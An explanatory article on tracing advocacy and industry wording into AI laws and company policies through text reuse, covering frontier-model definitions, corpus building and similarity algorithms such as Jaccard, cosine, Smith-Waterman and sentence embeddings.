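# Tracing advocacy language into AI laws and company policies through text reuse

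## What text tracing is and which AI documents it connects

Text tracing means following wording from one document into another to find where a law or policy got its language. Political scientists developed the technique to study legislatures. Researchers and campaigners now apply it to rules for artificial intelligence, where institutes, companies and advocacy groups have often published definitions before governments settled on theirs.

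One case dates from July 2023, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, defines "frontier models" as large-scale machine-learning models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and "exceed the capabilities currently present in" the best existing ones. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a briefing for the meeting at Bletchley Park that November, defines them as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in" the best models of the day and "can perform a wide variety of tasks". The two definitions share a seven-word phrase, and much of the rest is similar. The government wrote that it was building on definitions already in use among "civil society and corporate actors", but it named none of them.

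*Text reuse* is the appearance of the same or nearly the same wording in two documents, whatever the reason. It includes a government repeating itself, as when British officials also put their definition into the *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*. A *trace* is a documented path by which wording from an earlier text reappears in a later one. The earlier document, which the researcher suspects of supplying the wording, is the *source text*, and the later one is the *target text*. A document can be the source in one comparison and the target in another. For example, the definition in the Gradient Institute's *AI Safety Summit Policy Recommendations* combines the British wording with a research paper's phrase about capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". In that comparison, the British text is the likely source and an outside organisation wrote the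 target.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, though statutes define the term differently. A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build weapons. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager connected the three ideas in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford. They defined frontier models by the dangerous capabilities such models could have, and they expected those capabilities in models trained with substantially more computation than any before. The Frontier Model Forum's definition ranks models by ability and does not mention danger. The two definitions therefore imply different purposes for the rules, and anyone who copies one also copies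 its purpose.

*Boilerplate* is standard legal wording that many unrelated documents share and that says little about where a text came from, such as a clause that authorises spending, sets up a commission or orders a report. It is so common that it can hide the meaningful matches in a careless search. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, read by hand 3,400 passages that the 2010 US health care law shared with other bills. Only about 16 percent contained the same policy proposal, and boilerplate was the largest category. What counts as boilerplate depends on the subject. They included whistleblower protections, which makes sense for a health care law but would be a mistake for many AI bills, since Anderljung and colleagues list whistleblower protection among the ways regulators can learn what AI developers are doing.

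### Where the method came from

Scholars matched texts by eye long before they had computers. Duan (2025), in *Quantitative Intertextuality from the Digital Humanities Perspective*, mentions Chinese scholars who in 1818 were already listing parallels between a classical work, the *Han Shi Wai Zhuan*, and other ancient books. The automatic version came out of two unrelated trades. Plagiarism software looks for runs of words that two documents share. Molecular biologists had a similar problem with genetic sequences, which keep long common stretches even after mutations have altered a letter here and there, and in 1981 Smith and Waterman published an algorithm that finds such stretches while tolerating mismatches and gaps. Put words in place of genetic letters and the result is *passage alignment*: matching two texts word by word, allowing gaps and substitutions, to find their shared stretch.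 (It has nothing to do with "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.)

Political scientists brought these tools to lawmaking. The Monkey Cage's blog post *Where Did the Affordable Care Act Come From?* (2013) introduced the approach to general readers with the words "think plagiarism detection". Wilkerson and colleagues then published their full study of Congress. *Text as Policy*, by Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), applied the approach to about 500,000 state bills, and other researchers used related methods to look for bills that interest groups had written. Later work goes beyond shared strings of words. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021), for example, trains a classifier on pairs of bill subsections that people have labelled for similarity.

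Researchers began applying these methods to AI legislation once there was enough of it. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions from 2023 to April 2025. Roughly 30 percent concerned task forces, so a raw count of AI bills overstates how many contain rules that others could copy.

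### The documents at each end

Research papers are a common source text, but it is not always obvious whose views they represent. The white paper behind the GovAI article, Anderljung (2023), *Frontier AI Regulation*, has 24 authors, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Anderljung and colleagues called it healthy to suspect a bias towards company interests. If a sentence from this paper turns up in a statute, a reader could reasonably call it either academic advice or industry wording. The paper also went through four versions between 6 July and 7 November 2023, the last one after the Bletchley summit.

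A campaign group or a circle of researchers writes an open letter of a page or less and collects signatures, as the Future of Life Institute did in March 2023 when it asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Drafters of laws and company policies seldom copy a whole clause from a letter this short, and instead reuse a phrase or a number.

Consultation responses reach the people who write rules more directly, because a government office has asked for them. In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) requested views on national AI priorities. GovAI's reply, *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), is dated 7 July, one day after the white paper came out. *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for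 Information"* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, followed on 20 July and also concentrates on "frontier" systems. Markus Anderljung was the white paper's lead author and signed the GovAI reply. He was an adjunct fellow at CNAS, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him. Because of this overlap, a match between an official text and one of these documents does not show that officials used that particular document.

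A *model bill* is a template statute that an interest group, company or association writes for legislators to adapt. The AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress, was explicitly based on a model bill written by the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights organisation. In another case that Pham and colleagues describe, the news outlet Recorded Future News obtained a model bill that the human resources company Workday had reportedly developed and promoted. Companies also propose their own definitions and commitments that are not written as legislation, either alone or through bodies like the Frontier Model Forum.

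The public can see more of the drafting process for some target texts than for others. Officials in a president's or governor's office write executive orders, usually with the agencies that will carry them out, and rarely publish drafts. Diplomats negotiate summit declarations in private. A company safety policy describes which tests a developer will run on its models and what it will do about the results. Staff write the policy, and management can change it without a vote. The public record is by far the best for statutes. Legislators and their staff draft a bill, often with help from professional drafters and sometimes from lobbyists. A member introduces it, a committee may amend it and report it to the full chamber, and the chamber votes. The other chamber follows much the same steps. Once both have passed identical text, the president or governor signs or vetoes it.

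Most of those stages produce a published version. The 11,081 bills of the 2009–10 Congress came in 28,891 versions, and 62 percent of the bills that became law grew longer before enactment. Wording also moves between bills. The Affordable Care Act reached the president as HR 3590, which was a six-page bill on mortgage subsidies for members of the armed forces until the Senate replaced its contents with 906 pages on health care. Wilkerson and colleagues matched 312 of the act's 432 substantive sections to sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law in their own right. Researchers therefore need to trace passages, including those in bills that died in committee, because following the bill number would have turned up almost nothing.

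### Four claims that a trace may support

Shortly before the Bletchley summit Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who was taking part in it, complained online that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda". In support he said that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, asked him for a source. The exchange prompted Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the phrase, which reports a use in *China Daily* as early as March 2018. That undercuts the claim about coinage. But suppose OpenAI had coined the term. It still would not follow that industry set the agenda, because a claim about who first used a phrase is much weaker than a claim about who steered a government. People who trace wording may be making any of four claims, here from weakest to strongest:

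1. The two texts are similar.
2. The later text descends from the earlier one.
3. A known person or body carried the wording across.
4. The source made a difference to the outcome.

Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it, as another British case from 2023 shows. In April the government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. UKTN's trade press report on the change, *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023), defines frontier AI models using twenty consecutive words from the definition in GovAI's July article, ending with capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security".

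Measuring similarity requires only the two texts. Linder and colleagues argue for treating it as a continuum instead of sorting pairs into same and different. Twenty identical words is a lot for a definition. It is slightly uncertain whether those words were the government's own, because part of the press release, reposted in North East Technology Park's *Industry and national security heavyweights to power UK's Frontier AI Taskforce*, refers more loosely to systems that "could pose significant risks". However, Making Science Public attributes the twenty-word version to the government's announcement.

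Showing descent requires dates in the right order and a reason to rule out the other explanations, which are chance, boilerplate and a *common source*, meaning a third text from which both borrowed. The dates fit, since July comes before September, and a match of twenty words like these is very unlikely to be chance. A common source is harder to rule out. The white paper is a poor candidate because its definition is worded slightly differently, but an unpublished memo or a shared draft would leave the same evidence. Dates can also mislead. Wilkerson and colleagues point out that a bill that eventually becomes law may have shaped other bills while it was pending, so the borrowing may run opposite to the direction a researcher assumes. They consider it "impossible to prove" that one bill inspired an idea in another. Texts and dates can at most make descent much more likely than the alternatives.

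To name a carrier, a researcher needs evidence from outside the two texts, such as a record of a meeting, an email or a statement by someone involved. For example, the Affordable Care Act requires employers to give nursing mothers break time, in language that closely follows an earlier bill, and Representative Carolyn Maloney wrote on her website that she and Senator Jeff Merkley had got this provision of their bill into the act. The taskforce case has no such statement, but it does have a possible route, since 80,000 Hours reports that Anderljung spent much of 2022 on secondment to the Cabinet Office, advising on the UK's approach to AI regulation. However, that was before GovAI published the definition, and having worked there is not evidence that he passed on the wording.

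A source has *influence* if the target text or the decision behind it would have been different without that source. The government announced the taskforce and its £100 million in April, three months before GovAI's article appeared, so the article cannot have caused either. It may have influenced the new name and the narrower focus, but showing that would take much more than matching words. A researcher would need evidence of what officials would have done without the article, for example a draft from before July with a different definition.

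Influence can also leave no matching words. The requirement that individuals buy health insurance, a central part of the Affordable Care Act, had conservative origins. Mitt Romney, who backed a similar rule as governor of Massachusetts, said he took the idea from Newt Gingrich, who got it from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank. Comparing texts would reveal that chain only if some of the think tank's sentences had survived into the bills.

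## Choosing the question and collecting dated documents

Anyone tracing wording must decide which documents to compare. They can start from one source text and search later documents for its wording, start from one law and search earlier documents for the sources of its wording, or compare every document in a collection with every other.

The forward search suits a question about one organisation. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a report by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) searched the 1,804 bills described above for sentences from three model bills. This produced 5,412 pairs of documents, few enough for a person to read the best matches. The search also found a copied bill in Oklahoma that journalists had missed. But a forward search doesn't show where the rest of a flagged bill came from. A bill that shares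 fifteen sentences with a company's template might share fifty with an older privacy bill, and the search would miss this because it doesn't compare the two bills.

The backward search deals with that problem because it allows one law to have many sources, as the sections of the Affordable Care Act did. But it depends on which candidate documents are collected. For an AI law, these need to include research papers, consultation responses, company policies and foreign laws as well as bills. If the real source is missing, the best match will be another document that used the same words, and it may look convincing. Because the search starts from enacted laws, it also misses proposals that failed. A group that got one clause into a statute may have proposed forty others that were never adopted.

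Comparing every document with every other can reveal clusters that nobody suspected. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) does this for the advice that states give schools about AI. For each pair of documents, it counts the distinct *n-grams* (runs of n consecutive words) that both contain, at lengths of five, eight and ten words. In one example of copying, a guidance template from TeachAI shares text with the guidance of West Virginia and Utah. The paper calls the counts "undirected" because a shared phrase does not show which document used it first. Comparing everything also produces more accidental matches. Comparing 1,804 bills with each other makes about 1.6 million pairs. If one pair in a thousand matched by accident, the full comparison would produce about 1,600 false leads, while the forward search above would produce about five.

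### What the sampling rules leave out

All three searches run on a *corpus*, the collection of documents a researcher has chosen to analyse, and the rules for choosing those documents determine what the searches can find. Pham and colleagues published their rules in detail, so readers can work out which documents each rule would miss.

They took their bills from Open States, a public database of legislation run by the tracking company Plural. They started in January 2023 because ChatGPT had come out at the end of 2022 and many states had held no regular session that year, and they stopped in mid-April 2025 to finish the analysis. A clause in a 2023 bill may well come from a 2021 bill, but in this corpus the 2023 bill would look like the first to use it. The end date also matters more each year because the number of bills is growing. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, from the commercial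 tracking firm MultiState, gives fewer than 200 state AI bills for 2023, over 600 for 2024 and 1,200 for 2025.

The next filter used about fifty keywords, from "facial recog" to "frontier model". A bill that contained "artificial intelligence" or a phrase like "automated decision" passed the filter automatically. Any other bill needed either four keyword hits, counting repeats, or a high density of them. The density test requires the logarithm of hits divided by words to be at least −2, which means at least one hit per hundred words if the logarithm is to base ten. These tests were meant to drop bills that use a keyword only in passing, such as an Arizona bill on pornography that refers to facial recognition once. But they would also drop a 2,000-word bill that restricts facial recognition in a single clause and uses the term three times.

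The list of search terms leaves out the bare abbreviation "AI" because it is a word in Hawaiian, appears in "AI/AN" for American Indian and Alaska Native, and can label an item in a list that runs past "AA". The authors also report that their first search missed bills they already knew about, such as Utah's SB 131, so they added the phrase "Information Technology Act" to catch them. Nobody can count the missed bills that the authors did not know about, but checking a corpus against someone else's list gives a rough idea of how many there are.

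The rules also let in some off-topic documents, including a Texas resolution congratulating a high school's agricultural debate team and a Virginia bill on the care of infants born alive after an abortion. The Virginia bill probably qualified because state bills often reprint the section of existing law that they amend, and the reprinted text mentioned AI. Reprinting also complicates tracing, because two bills that amend the same section will share long passages of current law even if neither copied the other.

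Pham and colleagues then removed about 89 bills whose titles contained "budget", "fiscal" or "appropriation", since such bills cover many unrelated subjects. This is reasonable for sorting bills by topic but risky for tracing, because legislators often attach policy to money bills. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them parts of National Defense Authorization Acts. The titles of these acts usually include "for Fiscal Year", so the filter as written would discard them. The Observatory's analysts instead split each act into its separate AI provisions and enter each provision as its own document.

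They also excluded bills from Puerto Rico's legislature because their tools could not handle them. The legislature has introduced more than 20 bills on AI, generally in Spanish and apparently without official English translations. This corpus therefore cannot show whether American model bills reach Puerto Rico. Machine translation solves only part of the problem, because a clause that a drafter put into Spanish and software puts back into English may keep its meaning but no longer share any run of words with its source. Pham and colleagues recommend tools built by researchers who work in the language, with native speakers involved throughout.

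The length rule probably affects tracing the most. For the 245 bills of more than 5,000 words, the paper kept only the first 1,000 characters, plus 1,000 characters before and 2,000 after every keyword. On average, 23 percent of the words in these bills remained. The paper reports that the average bill across the full sample of 1,804 kept 89 percent of its length, but the share of all words lost is almost certainly much bigger than 11 percent, because the trimmed bills are the long ones. New York's A 3593, a privacy bill, mentions automated decisions only in its definitions and one other section. If a lobby group had written its clauses on penalties or audits, trimming could have deleted them. Trimming could also affect the count of copies, because the paper calls a bill "highly similar" to a model bill when at least ten of the model's sentences match, and a long bill that borrowed twelve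 might keep only six.

### Versions and dates

Pham and colleagues analysed only the most current version of each bill. That is enough to show that two texts resemble each other, but not when a sentence entered a bill, and without that date the order of borrowing is guesswork.

Suppose a legislator introduces a bill in February, a trade association publishes a letter in May, and a committee adds one of the letter's sentences to the bill in June. A researcher who files the June text under the February date will conclude that the association quoted the bill. The error can span years. According to MultiState, 44 states began the second year of a two-year session in 2026, and 23 of them let bills carry over from the first. A bill with a 2025 introduction date can therefore contain a sentence written in 2026.

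Researchers can estimate when a passage entered a bill by collecting every published version with its date, then noting the last version without the passage and the first version with it. The passage entered the bill between those two dates. A letter published before that interval could be the source, while one published after it could be the source only if a private copy had circulated earlier.

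Legislatures make this easier or harder depending on how they mark changes. California Legislative Information's *Bill Documents* explains that the state posts each amended version of a bill from latest to earliest, with deletions struck out and additions underlined. A strike-out may mean either that the bill deletes words from existing law or that an amendment deletes words from the bill. Pham and colleagues found that California marks changes inconsistently. SB 1047, an AI safety bill, marks changes between its versions but not its changes to existing law, while SB 354 marks both. Maryland uses different marks for the two kinds of change, according to a guide from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Capitals mark additions to existing law, brackets mark deletions from it, and underlining marks amendments to the bill.

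Software that extracts plain text from a PDF may lose all of this. A sentence that a committee struck out then reads as if it were still in the bill, and a researcher may credit an advocate with wording that legislators had rejected. A similar problem arises with federal bills even in plain text. An archived government guide, *Congressional Bills*, explains that the text files keep deleted passages between tags, so a program that strips the tags makes those passages look like part of the bill.

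In text extracted from PDFs, line numbers and page headers can land in the middle of sentences and break up runs of words that would otherwise match. Scans are worse, because software has to guess the letters from an image and can easily read the capital I in "AI" as a lowercase L. Open States gave scanned documents its lowest score in the *Open Legislative Data Report Card Methodology*. A researcher who finds no copying in a state should first check that the state's bills came through as readable text.

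Web pages need a retrieval date. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance documents from North Carolina and other states, lists the day its authors retrieved each document. For example, the North Carolina Department of State's document is dated 1 July 2025, and the authors retrieved it on 16 May 2026. When owners update a page continuously, only the retrieval date identifies which text the authors read.

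### Where to find the documents

Open States covers American bills well. It offers files with full text for each legislative session, updates them monthly, and had a July 2026 copy of its whole database available for download. Researchers can also get earlier versions of a bill there, because its programs collect links to the various versions and extract the text in a later step, as Open States' *Text Extraction* describes. Bills from Hawaii, Maryland and Montana need extra work because Plural's site can display them only as PDFs, according to its *why are some bills only available as a pdf*.

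LegiScan, another tracking service, has an archive of bill texts, amendments and supporting documents from 2010 onward. The full archive is 350 gigabytes, and researchers have to request it. LegiScan's *National Legislative Datasets* lists much smaller, free weekly files by state and session. For Congress, the best source is the Government Publishing Office (GPO) collection *Congressional Bills, 103rd Congress (1993-1994) to Present*, which has every published version of bills since 1993.

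Bill databases leave out executive orders, agency rules, foreign strategies and company commitments. The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a project of the Emerging Technology Observatory at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tries to bring these together. The Observatory's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026) reports that the collection held over 1,000 documents in June, including 67 added in the previous four months. The additions it highlights include an Arkansas law of April 2025 and a Ghanaian strategy dated October 2023, so a document can exist for years before it appears in AGORA.

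The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the AGORA dataset says it is meant to include all enacted and proposed federal laws and regulations on AI since 2020, along with enacted executive orders. Staff collect state and foreign documents ad hoc, and they list major corporate commitments among the areas they want to expand next. They record the day they retrieved each text but warn that their stored copies may be out of date, especially for bills that have not become law. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the search tool adds that archiving successive versions of a bill is not a current priority. AGORA is therefore useful for finding candidate documents but unreliable for establishing when a sentence first appeared.

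Consultation responses are scattered across the agencies that asked for them. The largest set on AI is on the website of NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, which posted 10,068 responses to the government's 2025 request for ideas on its AI Action Plan. Staff removed duplicates, submissions that did not address the request, and proprietary or copyrighted material. Removing duplicates discards evidence of text reuse, because identical letters from many senders reveal an organised campaign.

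Company policies have no equivalent database. Companies usually post them on their own websites and can change them at any time, so researchers rely on saved copies, either their own or those in public web archives. A saved copy shows that the wording was online on the day of capture, but not when it was first posted. If an archive saved a page in March and again in September, a sentence found only in the September copy could have been added on any day between.

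### Documents that nobody published

Some of the most important documents are in none of these collections. Lobbyists email suggested language to legislative staff. Lawyers send back *redlines*, copies of a draft with their proposed deletions and additions marked. Officials show drafts to selected outsiders before a consultation opens. People also agree on phrases in meetings that leave no written record.

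The gap hides some sources and also changes which source appears to have come first. The clearest AI case is the Workday model bill, which the public could read only from March 2024, when a news outlet published the text. Yet Pham and colleagues found bills from 2023 that closely resemble it, so ordering the documents by publication date makes Workday look like the copier. They suggest that the early bills may have shaped the template, or that Workday may have shared it privately with legislators before journalists obtained it. They do not know whether or when the company shared it, and they cite the case as an example of how hard it is to determine cause. Without the leak, there would have been no template to compare, and the first state to introduce its bill would have looked like the origin of the wording.

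A study that relies on public documents will also tend to credit the advocates who publish. Think tanks and campaign groups publish their proposals because publicity is part of their work, while a company's lawyers have little reason to post a redline.

Researchers can record a publication date as "public by March 2024" instead of "March 2024", because a text may be older than its publication date and its earliest possible date is often unknown. This wording keeps the uncertainty visible when someone later sorts the documents into order. Public records requests can sometimes recover emails between a legislator's office and an outside group, and a dated attachment is better evidence of which text came first than any number of matching sentences.

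## The algorithms that find shared passages

A researcher who has a dated collection still has to find the passages that its documents share. Several methods do this, and they can give very different scores to the same pair of sentences. Suppose a think tank publishes sentence A, and a later bill contains sentence B:

A: "A developer shall publish a safety framework for each covered model."

B: "A large developer shall publish on its website a safety framework for each covered model."

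B keeps all eleven words of A in their original order and adds four. Most readers would call it a copy that narrows the duty to large developers and specifies where they must publish.

### Cleaning and splitting the text

Software treats "Developer," and "developer" as different words until a cleaning step removes capitals and punctuation. Cleaning also removes line numbers and other stray text from PDFs, as Pham and colleagues did with their AI bills. Duan also describes reducing words to a common root, so that "developers" matches "developer", and deleting very common words or giving them less weight. Deleting common words is risky in legal texts because ready-made lists of them often include "not".

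The next step splits each document into units. Pham and colleagues compared sentences and skipped any with fewer than ten words. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* uses subsections, the smallest unit that American drafting styles share. It drops subsections of 30 words or fewer because their similarity is hard to measure. That minimum makes sense for a study of whole bills, but it would discard both A and B, along with any definition that short.

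### Counting shared runs of words

The simplest comparison lists every run of n consecutive words in each text and counts the runs that appear in both. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of three-word runs in A and B, two common scores are:

$$\text{Jaccard}=\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{|T_A\cup T_B|}\qquad\text{Containment of A in B}=\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{|T_A|}$$

Text A has 9 three-word runs and text B has 13. They share 6, such as "developer shall publish" and "each covered model", so together they contain 9 + 13 − 6 = 16 different runs. Their Jaccard similarity is 6/16 = 0.375, and the containment of A in B is 6/9 = 0.67.

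Jaccard is lower because everything B adds lowers the score, while containment measures only how much of A appears in B. The difference grows with the length of the target text. If B were one sentence in a bill with 10,000 different three-word runs, Jaccard would fall to about 0.0006, but containment would still be 0.67. Containment is therefore usually the better score for tracing a short source text into a long law.

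The choice of n matters just as much. The longest run that A and B share is the seven words from "a safety framework" to "covered model". With five-word runs, containment drops to 3/7 = 0.43, and with runs of eight or more words it is zero. Long runs rarely match by accident, but a few small edits to a copied sentence can leave no long run intact to match.

Counts of shared runs can also overstate borrowing because the runs overlap. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* reports 6,239 shared ten-word phrases. A copied 100-word passage contains 91 such phrases, so the number of separate borrowings is probably far smaller than 6,239.

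The Jaccard formula can also compare bills by their provisions instead of their words. The Center for Tech Responsibility (2025) at Brown University recorded which provisions each AI bill contained, then divided the number of provisions that a bill shared with a model bill by the number found in either. This score is the same whether a drafter copied a clause or completely reworded it. But someone has to read and code every bill, and two bills can score highly because they address the same problem, even if neither drafter saw the other's text.

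### Comparing word counts

Cosine similarity ignores word order. It treats each text as a list of word counts, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and measures the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\sum_w a_w b_w}{\sqrt{\sum_w a_w^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w b_w^2}}$$

In both sentences "a" appears twice and every other word appears once. The top of the fraction is 2 × 2 for "a" plus 1 for each of the other nine words in A, or 13. The sums of squares are 13 for A and 17 for B, so the cosine is 13/√(13 × 17) = 0.87. This is much higher than the Jaccard score because an inserted word no longer breaks the runs of words around it.

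The word "a" accounts for 4 of the 13 points, although it is unrelated to AI policy. A standard correction, TF-IDF, multiplies each count by a weight that shrinks as more documents in the collection contain the word. If every document contains "a", its weight is zero.

But no weighting scheme restores the lost word order. "The developer shall notify the office" and "The office shall notify the developer" have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, though they impose the duty on different parties. Cosine similarity is better for finding documents on the same subject than for showing that one drafter copied another's clause.

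### Discarding unlikely pairs

Comparing every document in detail is often impossible. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* covers more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 pieces of model legislation. Its developers estimated that comparing all of these in detail could take thousands of years.

Hashing reduces how many pairs of documents the software has to compare. A hash function turns each run of words into a number, and identical runs always get the same number. The software indexes which documents contain each number, then compares only documents that share some. It can also ignore numbers that appear in very many documents, since these usually come from stock phrases.

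A further refinement, winnowing, slides a window along the text and stores only the smallest number in each window. With three-word runs and a window of four numbers, any two texts that share six or more consecutive words are certain to have a stored number in common. The software would therefore match A and B on their seven-word run, but it might miss two texts that share only "developer shall publish".

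LID instead filters with a search engine, which ranks all documents by their similarity to the query document and passes only the top 100 to the detailed comparison. Because the ranking scores whole documents, a long bill with one borrowed page could easily miss the top 100, and later steps cannot recover it.

### Aligning passages

The Smith-Waterman algorithm, which came to lawmaking from genetics, is the detailed comparison in LID. It builds a grid with the words of A along one side and the words of B along the other. Each cell $H_{i,j}$ holds the best score of any matching passage that ends at word i of A and word j of B:

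$$H_{i,j}=\max\begin{cases}0\\ H_{i-1,j-1}+s(a_i,b_j)\\ H_{i-1,j}-1\\ H_{i,j-1}-1\end{cases}$$

Here LID sets $s$ to +2 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ, and the cells along the outer edges start at 0. The second line pairs the two words. The third and fourth lines each skip a word in one text and subtract one point. The zero lets a new passage start anywhere, so unrelated text before a match does not lower its score.

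For A and B, the best path starts with "a", which scores 2. Skipping "large" lowers the score to 1, and matching "developer shall publish" raises it to 7. Skipping "on its website" lowers it to 4, and matching the last seven words raises it to 18. The software finds the cell with the highest score and follows the path backwards to recover the passage. Two identical copies of A would score 22, so B's four added words lower the score by only four points.

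Longer insertions can split a match. If the bill had added seven words after "publish" instead of three, the score would have fallen from 7 to 0, and the algorithm would have returned only the last seven words, with a score of 14. This can easily happen in real bills because committees often insert whole qualifying clauses.

LID's developers found a decent set of matches using only scores above 100. An exact copy must be more than 50 consecutive words long to score that high. The twenty words that the taskforce's definition shared with GovAI's would score 40, so a cut-off of 100 is far too high for tracing definitions. The developers acknowledge the trade-off and suggest also checking lower scores.

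Smith-Waterman has two other weaknesses. It counts a synonym as a mismatch, so replacing "publish" with "release" lowers the score as much as replacing it with an unrelated word. It also matches words in the order they appear, so the score drops when a drafter rearranges them. *Learning Bill Similarity* gives the example of two federal wilderness bills that require an official to file a map with the same House and Senate committees but name the committees in opposite order. If a drafter moves a whole section, the algorithm can still find it, as long as the software reports several matching passages for each pair of texts and not just the best one.

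### Fuzzy sentence matching

Pham and colleagues used a faster method that compares characters, from the free software library RapidFuzz. It finds the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both texts, doubles its length, and divides by the combined length of the texts. All 67 characters of A appear in order in B, which has 88, so the score is 134/155, or 86 percent.

That score would be tiny if the second text were a whole bill. The *partial ratio* avoids this by comparing the shorter text with each stretch of the same length in the longer one and keeping the highest score. Pham and colleagues counted a sentence from a model bill as matched if its partial ratio reached 80 percent.

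B would narrowly fail this test, with a partial ratio of 104/134, or 78 percent. Any 67-character stretch of B that covers most of A's wording also includes "on its website", which leaves room for only 52 matching characters. Pham and colleagues could still detect a copied bill despite a few misses like this, because they looked for at least ten matching sentences. But a fixed cut-off of 80 percent is too strict for finding a single copied clause.

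### One changed word

Now suppose a committee takes sentence A and changes only "shall" to "may": "A developer may publish a safety framework for each covered model." Developers no longer have to publish anything. Yet this sentence scores at least as high against A as sentence B does on every measure:

| Measure | A and B | A and the "may" version |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word Jaccard | 0.375 | 0.50 |
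| Three-word containment of A | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cosine of word counts | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Smith-Waterman (22 for an exact copy) | 18 | 19 |
| Fuzzy partial ratio | 78% | 94% |

With a cut-off of 80 percent, the fuzzy test would accept the sentence that removed the duty and reject the one that kept it. The scores correctly show that the "may" version borrows more of A's wording, but they measure overlap in words or characters, not legal effect. A researcher who reports that a bill contains 90 percent of an advocate's clause should also report what changed in the other 10 percent.

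Alignment shows exactly which words differ, so software can flag changes to "shall", "may", "not", "unless" or any number. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) takes a similar approach to Romanian legislative texts. Alongside general similarity scores, it checks whether two texts contain the same article numbers, legal citations and dates, which general scores may miss.

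### Sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from a sentence. The network has learned from large amounts of text to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine between two lists. The same formula works on word counts, but embeddings can give a high score to phrases that share no words, such as "publish a framework" and "make its safety plan public".

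The network reads each passage only once, and comparing the lists afterwards is quick arithmetic. Duan reports that specialised search tools can handle tens of millions of passages on consumer hardware.

Long documents are a problem here too, because a single embedding for a whole bill blurs its subjects together. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) split 91 model policies on AI into 1,854 chunks of 200 words, each overlapping the next by 50. It compared every chunk with descriptions of 31 policy features and kept the highest score for each policy and feature, so a single relevant passage counts in full however long the document is.

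Embeddings are unreliable on precise details. *Project Alexandria* (2025) scrambled the word order of scientific abstracts and found that even heavily scrambled versions often had high cosine similarity to the originals. It concluded that cosine scores cannot show whether two texts state the same facts, including the same numbers. A bill that raised a compute threshold tenfold could therefore score as almost identical to its source.

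Cut-offs for these scores vary. *U.S. State Guidance* found 88 sentence matches with a cosine of at least 0.98, which is very strict, while a study of Chinese poetry that Duan describes used 0.9. A score of 0.9 from one network may mean something quite different from 0.9 from another, so researchers have to read a sample of matches at several score levels before they choose a cut-off.

### A classifier trained on bills

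*Learning Bill Similarity* measured accuracy by having people read samples on a larger scale. The team divided the 10,621 bills of the 2009–10 Congress into subsections and randomly chose pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity between 0.85 and 1. Nine annotators labelled the pairs as identical, almost identical, related, partially related or unrelated. After the team removed boilerplate, 4,721 labelled pairs remained.

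Even after people had removed the boilerplate, more than half of the pairs to which this network gave a cosine above 0.85 (2,417 pairs) were unrelated, meaning they shared no policy idea.

The team then trained language models to assign the classes. The best, RoBERTa, was trained first on 10,000 artificial pairs that software had made by swapping, inserting and deleting words, and then on 3,305 of the labelled pairs. It classified 88.9 percent of unseen pairs correctly. Smith-Waterman, with a simple statistical model to turn its scores into classes, classified 60.3 percent correctly. Labelling every pair "unrelated" would have been correct about half the time.

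The paper also reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged matches that are real) and recall (the share of real matches that are flagged):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

RoBERTa had an average F1 of 79.9 out of 100 across the five classes, compared with 37.3 for Smith-Waterman. RoBERTa scored 96.9 on identical pairs but only 51.9 on partially related ones, the class on which the annotators also agreed least. In partially related pairs, a drafter kept one idea and replaced the rest, as often happens to an advocate's proposal.

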